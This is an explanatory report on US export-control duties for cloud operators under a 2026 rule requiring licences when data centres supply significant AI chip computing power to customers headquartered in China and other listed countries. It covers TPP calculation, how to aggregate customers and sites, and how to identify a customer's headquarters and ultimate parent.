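# Export-control duties of cloud operators when remote access to AI chips requires a licence

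## How export controls came to cover rented computing power

Export controls are laws that determine which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, where they may go and who may use them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. These rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, BIS has used the EAR to restrict China's supply of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). For four years, those restrictions covered selling and shipping chips but not renting out their computing power over the internet.

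That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The remote-access rule, as this report calls it, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Operators, the companies that run such data centres or sell computing power from them, now have duties under export-control law, which was written mainly for people who ship goods.

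### Exports, reexports and transfers

The EAR apply to items, meaning physical goods, software and technology. An item that is "subject to the EAR" generally remains so wherever it goes. These items include American goods and, under the foreign direct product rule, certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan can therefore still be subject to US law in a Malaysian data centre.

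Three kinds of event can require a licence. An export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. A reexport is its shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the end user or end use of an item within a single foreign country. Some licence requirements depend on the destination. Others, known as end-user and end-use controls, depend on who will get the item or what they will do with it.

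When a data centre owner in Johor, Malaysia, orders AI servers from California, the shipment is an export. If the owner later sells some of the servers to a company in Thailand, the delivery is a reexport, and if it sells them to another Malaysian company, the sale is an in-country transfer. An AI developer headquartered in Shanghai might instead open an account with the data centre, upload its training data, run the servers for three months and download the finished model. The developer would have had the full benefit of the chips, but the servers would have stayed in Johor under the same owner and operator. On BIS's long-standing view, renting them out in this way is not an export, reexport or in-country transfer.

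In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this position in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that before the interim final rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence.

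Companies built businesses on selling remote access to chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that provides Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. US authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. That would be an older kind of violation, in which hardware crosses a border, and is separate from the renting.

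### From October 2022 to December 2026

The US tightened, loosened and restructured its chip controls several times before extending them to rented computing power. In the list below, "listed country" means Macau or any country in the EAR's Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. For export-control purposes, China includes Hong Kong.

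- 7 October 2022: BIS releases its first broad controls on advanced computing chips and chip-making equipment. It updates them a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- 17 November 2023: The licence requirement begins to follow the company as well as the country. A supplier now needs a licence to deliver advanced chips to a company headquartered in a listed country, or to its subsidiary, even when the delivery goes somewhere else.
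- 2 October 2024: BIS opens a pre-approval scheme for data centres that want advanced chips sooner. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to hand over detailed information about their customers.
- 13 January 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.
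- May 2025: BIS, now under the Trump administration, announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS relaxes its policy on certain chips for China and Macau, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In the same month the House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS license remote access itself.
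- 31 May 2026: BIS issues guidance confirming that the requirement of November 2023 still applies to subsidiaries of listed-country companies operating elsewhere.
- 16 November 2026: BIS puts the remote-access rule on public display. The rule appears in the Federal Register on 19 November and takes effect that day.
- December 2026: The rule is in force while BIS collects public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

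The AI Diffusion Rule caused much of the confusion in the middle of this period. It would have set up a worldwide, tiered licensing system for advanced chips and controls on the weights of certain AI models (the numbers that a model learns in training). BIS never enforced the rule but did not formally repeal it for a year and a half, and companies could not tell which older requirements still applied. The guidance of May 2026 addressed one such doubt, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The remote-access rule then repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement and its controls on model weights. The parts that remain include a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items, according to *BIS Issues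 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

BIS had also begun using its approval of chip purchases to supervise who logs in to the chips. Under its 2024 data-centre scheme, it asked about customers. The January 2026 policy was more direct. One of its conditions for approval, published in the Federal Register, required the recipient of the chips to run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. Those conditions bound only companies that sought that approval. The November rule applies the same technique much more widely.

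### What the remote-access rule does

By late 2026 the law had an odd asymmetry. A supplier needed a licence to deliver advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but the subsidiary could rent identical chips from the data centre next door and nobody needed a licence at all. BIS presents the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls" on companies with headquarters in listed countries. Its stated worry is that such companies could use rented chips to train and run advanced models for military and intelligence work, including weapons development and cyber-espionage. (The rule's text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where most people would write "AI", following an executive order on terminology.)

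The core of the rule is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires anyone who exports, reexports or transfers covered chips to have a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are destined for a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a listed-country customer. A listed-country customer is a company that is headquartered in a listed country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company itself operates. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power summed across chips. BIS will review applications case by case.

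The control also covers chips already in place. If a data centre abroad received its chips for a permitted purpose and later begins to supply a significant volume of computing power to listed-country customers, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence. This is because the EAR include a change of end use within a foreign country in their definition of an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay where they are. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement applies even if the company that now has the chips had no part in the original sale.

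An operator that was already supplying such customers before 19 November 2026 has 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise, in the rule's words, it may "face future export restrictions". The data-centre control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

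BIS has formally kept its old position, in that it has not declared a login to be an export. Wiley Rein considers that the rule materially narrows the earlier view but does not entirely upend it. The rule's treatment of the past may be more disputed. Morrison Foerster describes its assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave listed-country companies remote access as significant but contestable. Those assertions matter to any operator that relied on the 2009 opinion.

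Other parts of the rule affect operators less directly. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files reports. The rule also narrows the ways chip factories and packaging companies can show that a customer's design falls outside the strictest controls. Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

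The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that officials at the National Security Council and the Treasury wrote the rule and directed its release. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The week before, according to ABC News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Operators need to know who will explain the text, since they will be putting their questions to an agency that says it did not draft it.

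The rule is "interim final", which means that it binds companies now, although BIS may still revise it after reading the comments. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual round of notice and comment beforehand, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

### Why a licence on chips puts duties on cloud operators

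A chip supplier cannot judge whether it needs a licence without knowing whom the data centre will serve, and usually only the operator can tell it. Once the chips are installed, the operator also decides whether to take on new customers, and so may bring about a change of use. BIS therefore expects both data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from listed countries.

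In practice the work falls into this order:

1. Count the computing power that goes to listed-country customers and compare the total with the threshold.
2. Identify each customer, the place of its headquarters and its ultimate parent.
3. Investigate any warning sign that a customer is not what it appears to be, because "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability.
4. Apply to BIS for a licence before supplying more than the threshold, or within the 90 days if the service was already running.
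5. Record the counts, the checks and the reasons for each decision.
6. Pass the same requirements on to resellers, which buy computing power and sell it to customers of their own, since the rule covers indirect access too.

Steps one and two are linked because an operator has to identify its listed-country customers before it can add up the computing power they use. An operator with no such customers needs no licence under section 744.24, but it has to do some of this work to find out that it has none.

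Licensing access itself would be a different kind of control, because customers would need permission to use a chip over a network, whether or not anyone had shipped the chip or changed its purpose. The 2018 Act gives BIS authority over exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Remote use does not fit easily into any of these categories, so supporters of access licensing want Congress to add it to the statute. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the Remote Access Security Act in the House, argued that the existing "physical export controls" let China reach American technology through the cloud. The bill was not yet law when ABC News described it in mid-November 2026. A Shanghai start-up that rents a handful of chips in Johor is far below the threshold of the remote-access rule, but under the bill BIS could require a licence even for that use.

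### Which operators the rule reaches now

Whether section 744.24 covers a data centre abroad depends on where its customers have their headquarters. A data centre in Norway or Japan is covered if it supplies more than the threshold to customers headquartered in listed countries. So is an American cloud company's data centre in Singapore, because the exemption for US-headquartered companies applies only to the separate licence requirement for the five named countries, not to the control on remote access. Johnson's description of the new restrictions as applying to data centres located in arms-embargoed countries is therefore much too narrow.

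It is less clear whether the new control covers data centres inside the United States. BIS refers to data centres "wherever located" when it sets out the control, which on its own would include American ones. But elsewhere in the same preamble it describes its concern as computing power in "foreign data centers", and it applies the provision on later changes of use to an "overseas data center".

The definitions of the three licensable events support the narrower reading. Delivering chips from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, because the chips stay in the country. Reexports and in-country transfers are defined as happening outside the United States, so the Virginia operator makes neither when it takes on a customer from Shanghai. On this reading, the operator can rent to that customer without a licence under section 744.24, although sanctions or other parts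 of the EAR may still rule out a particular customer. But this is an inference from the definitions, and the text includes the words "wherever located", so an American operator with large listed-country customers has good reason to ask BIS to confirm it.

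## Counting whether a data centre supplies enough computing power to need a licence

An operator outside the United States has to reduce its servers and contracts to one number, the aggregate TPP that it supplies to listed-country customers, and check whether that number is above 12,000,000. The arithmetic is short. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what goes into the sum: which chips, which customers, which sites, and whether a chip counts if a customer has reserved it but left it idle. (Telling who is a listed-country customer is a separate task, covered in the next section.)

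### Which chips and servers count

The EAR sort controlled items by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code for an entry on BIS's list of controlled items. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), section 744.24 covers the following:

- ECCN 3A090, which contains advanced computing chips, except for 3A090.c, which contains high-bandwidth memory
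- ECCN 4A090, which contains computers and electronic assemblies built around such chips
- related ".z" items, such as 5A002.z and 5A992.z
- software and technology associated with any of these

The main entry, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is 5.92 or more. A second entry, 3A090.b, covers some less powerful data-centre chips. The ordinary processors that run websites and databases fall well below these levels.

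Many AI chips and servers have encryption functions, which can put them under the ECCNs for encryption equipment instead of 3A090 or 4A090. The .z suffix marks the ones that also reach the performance levels for advanced chips, so an operator can't leave a server out of the count just because its invoice lists it as 5A992. The manufacturer can normally supply the full ECCN, including the suffix.

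### Working out the TPP of a chip

The technical notes to ECCN 3A090 define TPP as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the basic step in running a neural network. Manufacturers conventionally count this as two operations, so the TOPS or teraflops figure on a data sheet is usually "2 × MacTOPS". The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. In practice, the operator multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result is its TPP.

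The headline speeds in Nvidia's data sheets often assume "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and this doubles the figure. The technical notes require the "dense" speed, which is the speed without sparsity. Nvidia advertises the version of the H100 used in large servers at 3,958 teraflops for 8-bit numbers with sparsity, or 1,979 without. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit calculation gives the same answer because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long.

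The operator calculates aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of the individual chips. In August 2026, CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, carried BIS instructions for licence applicants to do this for each item they wanted to export. The table below applies the method to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Dense speed and bit length | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 | Servers or racks |
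|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 eight-chip servers |
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 758 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 334 | 42 eight-chip servers |
| Rubin, training speed | 35,000 at 4 bits | 140,000 | 86 | two 72-chip racks |
| Rubin, inference speed | 50,000 at 4 bits | 200,000 | 61 | one 72-chip rack |

Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip, has two rows because Nvidia advertises two speeds for 4-bit numbers, a lower one for training models and a higher one for inference (running them). The higher speed depends on a feature that compresses data inside the chip. If that feature is a form of sparsity, the lower speed is the right one to use. The choice of speed matters to an operator with a single rack, which has an aggregate TPP of 10,080,000 at the lower speed and 14,400,000 at the higher. The operator should ask which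 TPP Nvidia uses in its own export classification, and assume the higher figure until Nvidia replies.

The TPP of different chip types is added together in the same way. A customer with 300 H100s and 200 B200s has 11,949,600 TPP, just under the threshold. Two more B200s would take it over.

### What the threshold measures

TPP is a rate, so it does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend has 15.8 million TPP, the same as if it had rented them for a year. How heavily the customer uses the chips does not matter either, because the formula uses their theoretical peak performance.

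A customer can do a lot of computing without passing the threshold if it takes longer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million hours of chip time on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same TPP in this calculation, so the cluster came to 32.4 million TPP, well over the threshold. But 757 H100s, the most a customer can use without passing the threshold, could supply the same number of chip-hours in about five months. The threshold therefore limits how quickly a listed-country customer can train a model like V3 in one data centre more than it limits whether the customer can train one.

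The threshold also tightens as chips improve. Passing it takes 95 servers of H100s but only one or two racks of Rubins. An operator that replaces old servers with the same number of new ones may therefore need a licence even if its customer notices no change in the service.

The control's wording on supplying computing power is also broad. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes it as covering "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a listed-country company. The word "for" seems to cover cases where the company never logs in, such as when a Shanghai developer pays an operator in Osaka to train a model on its behalf and send it the result. "Indirect" most obviously covers sales through a reseller.

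The rule's wording is harder to interpret for an operator that hosts a model and charges by the query, because thousands of companies may share the same chips, each for a fraction of a second. An operator could reasonably attribute to each customer the largest number of chips that customer's queries occupy at once. But the rule doesn't fit this kind of service very well, so an operator with heavy query traffic from China should ask BIS before relying on that method.

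### Whether to add customers together

Suppose 50 unrelated start-ups headquartered in China each rent 16 H100s at the same data centre. Each start-up's chips provide about 253,000 TPP, around 2% of the threshold. Together, the start-ups rent 800 chips, which provide 12.7 million TPP. The operator needs a licence only if it must add up the computing power of all 50.

BIS's explanation of the rule can be read as counting computing power either for each customer separately or for several customers together. Its description of the control refers to a significant volume of computing power going to "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, which suggests counting one customer at a time. A few lines later, its discussion of data centres that change their use refers to "companies". The law firms differ in the same way. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing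 Capabilities* uses the singular, and Morrison Foerster uses the plural.

The phrase "an entity" doesn't settle whether to count customers separately or add them together, because American legal drafting usually treats the singular as including the plural. The rule's purpose gives some support to counting them separately. BIS says it is worried about the training and running of advanced models, and 50 start-ups with two servers each can't pool their chips to train one (unless they are less independent than they look). But separate counting would make the rule very easy to avoid, because a developer that wanted 2,000 chips could open three accounts under three company names. BIS also describes its target as data centres that supply significant volumes to listed-country companies, which more naturally refers to the data centre's total.

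Adding all listed-country customers together is the safer course, and probably the better reading. But an operator with many small Chinese customers may then have to turn some away or apply for a licence that the other reading would make unnecessary. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how to aggregate as key issues for companies to raise in comments to BIS.

An operator that counts customers separately should still add together those that share an ultimate parent, because computing power supplied to two subsidiaries of the same Beijing group is at least indirectly for the group.

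### When to add sites together

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate each other's data over a network, so that they work as one. The links can be digital, so distance seems to be irrelevant. Sites in Tokyo and Osaka may be linked if one scheduling system sends jobs to whichever has free chips. Two halls on the same street may be separate data centres if they share only an owner.

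In this example, an operator has sites in Tokyo and Osaka and two unrelated listed-country customers. Customer A rents 400 H100s in Tokyo and 200 in Osaka. Customer B rents 120 B200s in Tokyo and 100 in Osaka.

| | Customer A | Customer B | Both customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 6,332,800 | 4,320,000 | 10,652,800 |
| Osaka | 3,166,400 | 3,600,000 | 6,766,400 |
| Both sites, if linked | 9,499,200 | 7,920,000 | 17,419,200 |

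The operator exceeds the threshold only if the sites are linked and the customers are added together. If Customer A takes another 200 H100s in Osaka, its own total across the two sites rises to 12,665,600 TPP. The operator then needs a licence if the sites are linked, whether or not it adds the customers together. If the sites are separate, it still needs none, because Osaka has 9,932,800 TPP for the two customers combined.

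A cloud company clearly has linked data centres if it sells capacity from a common pool, moves work between sites and keeps copies of customers' data at each. A company whose sites share only a billing system and a website probably doesn't, because these neither balance workloads nor replicate data. Many operators fall between these cases, for example by offering customers a fast private connection between two sites and letting them decide whether to run one job across both. Morrison Foerster's description joins sharing, balancing and replicating with "and", which implies that a site must do all three, but an operator that sells such a connection to a large Chinese developer would be taking a risk by relying on that reading.

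Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites assess whether BIS might treat them as one, and consider separating the computing power that serves listed-country customers from the rest. In the example, the operator could give Customers A and B their own schedulers, storage and networks at each site, with no route for jobs or data between Tokyo and Osaka. This would help show that the sites are not linked for those customers. It would not reduce the total within Tokyo, which is a single data centre however the operator arranges its internal network.

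Passing the threshold also affects an operator's later chip purchases. The licence requirement applies to chips destined for use in a data centre that supplies significant computing power to listed-country companies, and the wording does not limit it to chips that those companies will use. If the Tokyo data centre passes the threshold because of Customers A and B, a supplier that knows this would appear to need a licence to deliver new servers there, even if the operator bought them for a Japanese bank. Supplying slightly too much computing power to one customer could therefore delay the expansion of the whole site, which is another reason to use physically separate facilities.

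### Installed, reserved or used capacity

Suppose a data centre has 2,000 H100s, and a Shanghai customer has a contract for 800 of them but in a typical week runs jobs on no more than 500 at once. Does the operator count the 31.7 million TPP of all the installed chips, the 12.7 million of the chips under contract, or the 7.9 million of the 500 chips that the customer uses at most in a typical week?

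The largest figure, installed capacity, is the least plausible measure. Under it, nearly every big AI data centre would need a licence as soon as it sold a few hours of chip time to one small Chinese company. BIS and both law firms use "significant" to describe the computing power that goes to listed-country companies, and Morrison Foerster says that the control applies "when access exceeds" the threshold. Neither wording suggests that chips used only by other customers should be counted.

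Choosing between reserved and used capacity is harder. The word "access" favours reserved capacity, since the Shanghai customer can use all 800 chips whenever it likes. The timing of the test does too, because a supplier has to judge whether a data centre "will provide" significant computing power before delivery, when the contracts exist but the usage doesn't. In favour of used capacity, BIS also writes of data centres that "supply" compute, and an operator can argue that it hasn't supplied a chip that sat idle. On that view, the customer in the example would be below the threshold, at least until it started a bigger job. The operator would have to prevent that job, even though the contract entitles the customer to all 800 chips.

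That practical problem makes reserved capacity the more sensible measure for most operators, and it is also the one they can control in advance. On-demand services need a small adjustment, because a customer may have a reservation for 300 H100s (4.7 million TPP) and permission to expand to 900 (14.2 million TPP) at busy times. An operator should count the higher figure or reduce the permission. A technical limit that the customer can't override is better evidence than a promise in the contract. A cap of 750 H100s, for instance, keeps the count at 11,874,000 TPP if the operator has no other listed-country customers to add.

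### The exclusion for recommender systems

BIS excludes commercial recommender systems because it believes they don't pose the same threat to national security as other uses of advanced chips. These systems can use very large numbers of chips, so the exclusion is valuable to big Chinese internet companies and the operators that serve them.

The exclusion applies to a kind of work and does not generally exempt the companies that do it. ByteDance, the Beijing company behind the video app Douyin, runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops large language models, and the same chips can do either job. The technical distinction has also become less clear, because companies increasingly build recommenders with the same type of neural network used in language models. A model that ranks videos from a user's viewing history falls within the exclusion on any reading. A chatbot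 that discusses products and sometimes recommends one qualifies much less clearly, and training a general language model that the company will later adapt for recommendations appears to be what BIS wants to control.

If a listed-country customer does both recommendation and other work in one data centre, the natural approach is to leave out the recommender chips and count the others. For a customer with 1,000 H100s, of which 600 rank videos and 400 train a language model, this gives 6.3 million TPP. A stricter reading would exclude the recommender chips only if the customer did nothing else there, so all 1,000 would count, giving 15.8 million TPP. The reason BIS gives for the exclusion supports the first approach, because ranking videos is no more dangerous when the same company also trains a language model there.

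The operator would still have to show which chips are used for which work. A label on the customer's order form is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be a separate cluster for the recommender work, a contract that forbids other uses, and a technical description of the model from the customer. The operator can then check the description against information it already has for running the service. A recommender that answers live requests tends to be busiest when people are awake, while a large training run keeps many chips busy in step for days or weeks. The pattern isn't conclusive, since recommenders also need training, but the operator would have reason to question the customer if a cluster said to be ranking videos showed no daily rhythm at all.

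Shared clusters are riskier because a customer can move chips from one use to another. If the customer in the example moves 400 of its ranking chips to language-model training every night, when fewer people are watching videos, it has 800 chips on that work and 12.7 million TPP outside the exclusion until morning. An operator that can't see or prevent such a switch would do better to count all 1,000 chips.

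### When an existing data centre passes the threshold

An operator may pass the threshold long after its chips arrive. Since the EAR treat a change of end use abroad as an in-country transfer, the operator then needs a licence for chips that haven't moved. Signing a large new customer is the obvious way for this to happen, but several others are easier to miss:

- An existing customer expands. A listed-country customer that goes from 700 H100s to 760 takes the operator over the threshold.
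- The operator upgrades. Replacing a customer's 400 H100s with 400 B200s raises its total from 6.3 million to 14.4 million TPP.
- A customer changes hands. If a Beijing company buys a Seoul start-up that rents 900 H100s, the operator's count goes up by 14.2 million overnight.
- The operator connects two sites that it used to run separately, and so may turn them into linked data centres.
- A customer moves chips from recommender work to something else.

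Morrison Foerster says that the test for an exporter is what it has "knowledge" of at the time of the transaction. A supplier that delivered chips in 2025 for a permitted purpose, with no reason to expect any other, does not appear to breach section 744.24 if the operator later takes on a Shanghai customer in 2027, because the operator rather than the supplier makes the new transfer.

Operators whose equipment is mostly foreign may hope to rely on the EAR's *de minimis* rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made product is generally outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations under the heaviest US restrictions. For example, a Japanese company might build a $100 million computing system with cooling, power supplies, storage and $20 million of American chips. Because the chips make up 20% of its value, the system would ordinarily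 be outside the EAR when the company sold it to a data centre in another country.

Morrison Foerster describes the new control as a "see-through" provision, meaning that BIS applies it to covered chips even when they are inside a foreign product. Companies that reexport or transfer the product can't rely on the *de minimis* rule if there is knowledge of a prohibited use at any point in the supply chain. The foreign direct product rule can also bring chips made outside the United States under the EAR, regardless of the value of any American parts.

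### What to measure continuously

An annual audit would miss most of these changes. To know where it stands on a given day, an operator needs a current record, for each site and each listed-country customer, of:

- the number of covered chips of each model and the TPP figure for that model
- the most chips that the customer can use at once, including reservations and permitted bursts
- the most that it has actually used at once
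- the chips that the operator has left out as recommender work, and why
- any network, storage or scheduling system that connects the site to another

The operator also needs to know the headquarters and ultimate parent of each of its other customers, since a takeover could make any of them a listed-country customer. If a customer is a reseller, the operator needs equivalent information about the companies that buy from it.

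Until BIS settles how to count, it makes sense for an operator to keep two totals. The higher total would add all listed-country customers and all sites that might be linked, use reserved capacity, and include any recommender work that the operator can't verify. The lower total would use the narrower readings. If the higher total is at or below 12,000,000, the disputes over wording don't affect whether the operator needs a licence. If both totals are above that threshold, the operator has little basis for arguing that it needs no licence. If only the higher total is above it, the operator knows which interpretation it is relying on and can ask BIS about it.

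The totals should include contracts that the operator has signed but not yet begun to fulfil, because it must hold a licence before it supplies more than the threshold. For example, a contract to provide a Shanghai customer with 800 H100s next March should count as soon as it is signed, even if the servers have not been installed.

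## Finding out where a customer and its ultimate parent are based

Whether a customer belongs in the count depends on where it and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A typical sign-up form doesn't collect either location. It collects a billing address and perhaps a country of registration, and a company run from Beijing may be able to truthfully give Singapore for both.

### Four facts that are easy to confuse

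Nationality applies to a person, such as the employee who opens the account. A company's place of incorporation is the country under whose law it exists. Its headquarters is where people run it, often in a different country. The ultimate parent's headquarters is where people run the company at the top of the customer's chain of ownership or control.

Section 744.24 uses only the two headquarters facts, and either one is enough. The invented customers below show how the four can come apart.

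| Customer | Incorporated in | Its headquarters | Ultimate parent's headquarters | Listed-country customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up founded by Chinese citizens | Canada | Toronto | No parent | No |
| Internet group | Cayman Islands | Beijing | No parent | Yes |
| The internet group's sales company | Ireland | Dublin | Beijing | Yes |
| German carmaker | Germany | Munich | No parent | No |
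| The carmaker's Chinese subsidiary | China | Shanghai | Munich | Yes |

The case in the last row is the easiest to miss. The carmaker's Chinese subsidiary has a German parent but is headquartered in Shanghai. If its engineers work through the Munich company's cloud account, some of the computing power goes "to or for" an entity headquartered in China, even though the operator's contract is with the Munich company. An operator should therefore ask a multinational customer which subsidiaries will use the service, and perhaps give any Chinese subsidiary a separate account with its own cap.

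Where someone logs in from does not decide the matter either. A Munich engineer on a business trip to Shanghai is still working for a company headquartered in Germany. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does use location in its January 2026 policy on chips for China and Macau, which requires a licence applicant to list remote users that are "located in", or have a headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. An operator can't reuse that list for section 744.24, because that section uses Country Group D:5, which is much longer.

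Under a different part of the EAR, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. An operator may therefore have good reason to record its own engineers' nationalities, but the nationalities of a customer's staff don't show where the customer or its ultimate parent is based.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

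BIS has applied the same two headquarters tests to chip deliveries since November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule put them in doubt by moving the requirement for the most powerful chips from section 744.23 of the EAR to section 742.6, where it became part of a worldwide requirement. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, and exporters asked whether the older one had gone too. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, complicated matters further on 12 May 2026. It decided that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a "rule" that could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress.

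In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the November 2023 licence requirement still applied, wherever outside the United States the chips were going. An analysis on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' commentary, advises companies that had read the non-enforcement policy as a broader relaxation to review their recent transactions.

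The guidance is about who receives chips, so an operator should first apply the tests to itself. If a Shanghai group owns a data-centre company in Johor, suppliers need a licence to send that company even one covered chip, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security kept a presumption of denial for such applications. An independent operator in Johor could rent the same group up to 757 H100s without a licence, provided it had no other listed-country customers to count towards that limit.

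BIS also gave some relief to data centres that already had the chips. Until BIS gives further notice, the guidance doesn't require "bona fide operators" whose activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their equipment. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS neither defined "bona fide operators" nor said when it would give that notice. The relief doesn't mention new purchases. It also offers little protection from section 744.24, which BIS adopted almost six months later with a separate 90-day period for existing services.

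### What "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" mean

BIS does not define either term in the May guidance or its January 2026 policy. The EAR's general definitions are in part 772, which BIS publishes on its website as *Definitions of Terms*. The remote-access rule amends part 772, so an operator should check the amended version and section 744.24 before relying on the ordinary meaning of the words.

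The US Supreme Court's decision in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010) offers a useful comparison for interpreting "headquartered". The Court held that a company's "principal place of business", which affects whether it can be sued in federal court, is where its senior officers direct and control its activities. The Court called this place the "nerve center". It will normally be the headquarters, but not if the supposed headquarters is only an office where the board holds its meetings. The case did not concern export controls and does not bind BIS, but it suggests that an official would not accept a nominal head office in Singapore if the chief executive and finance director worked in Shenzhen.

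Accounting offers the nearest comparison for "ultimate parent". A parent company combines the accounts of the companies it controls with its own, and the ultimate parent is the one that no other company controls. Under international accounting standards, control depends on the power to direct another company's main activities and a share in the resulting gains or losses. A company can have that power with less than half of the votes, for example if it holds 45% and thousands of small investors hold the rest. An operator that looks only for an owner with more than 50% of the votes will therefore miss some parents.

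### Ownership or control short of a parent company

Operators' due diligence must cover "any" direct or indirect ownership or control from a listed country, not just a parent company there. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers here to "persons", which in the EAR covers individuals as well as organisations. The inquiry is therefore wider than the licence test. If a resident of Guangzhou owns 10% of a Danish software company, the operator should find that out. The stake doesn't make the Danish company a listed-country customer, but it gives the operator a reason to check whether the shareholder has rights that go beyond the 10%.

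The word "any" sets no minimum percentage, and an operator can't identify every shareholder of a listed company. A workable approach is to ask for all holders of 10% or more, plus anyone with special voting or appointment rights, however small their stake. BIS has not endorsed 10% or any other threshold for this purpose.

Another BIS measure, the affiliates rule of September 2025, does use a percentage. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other parties to which suppliers may not send certain items without a licence. A committee of officials from several departments generally decides by majority vote whom to add (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The affiliates rule would automatically extend the restrictions to companies owned 50% or more by parties on the Entity List or certain other lists.

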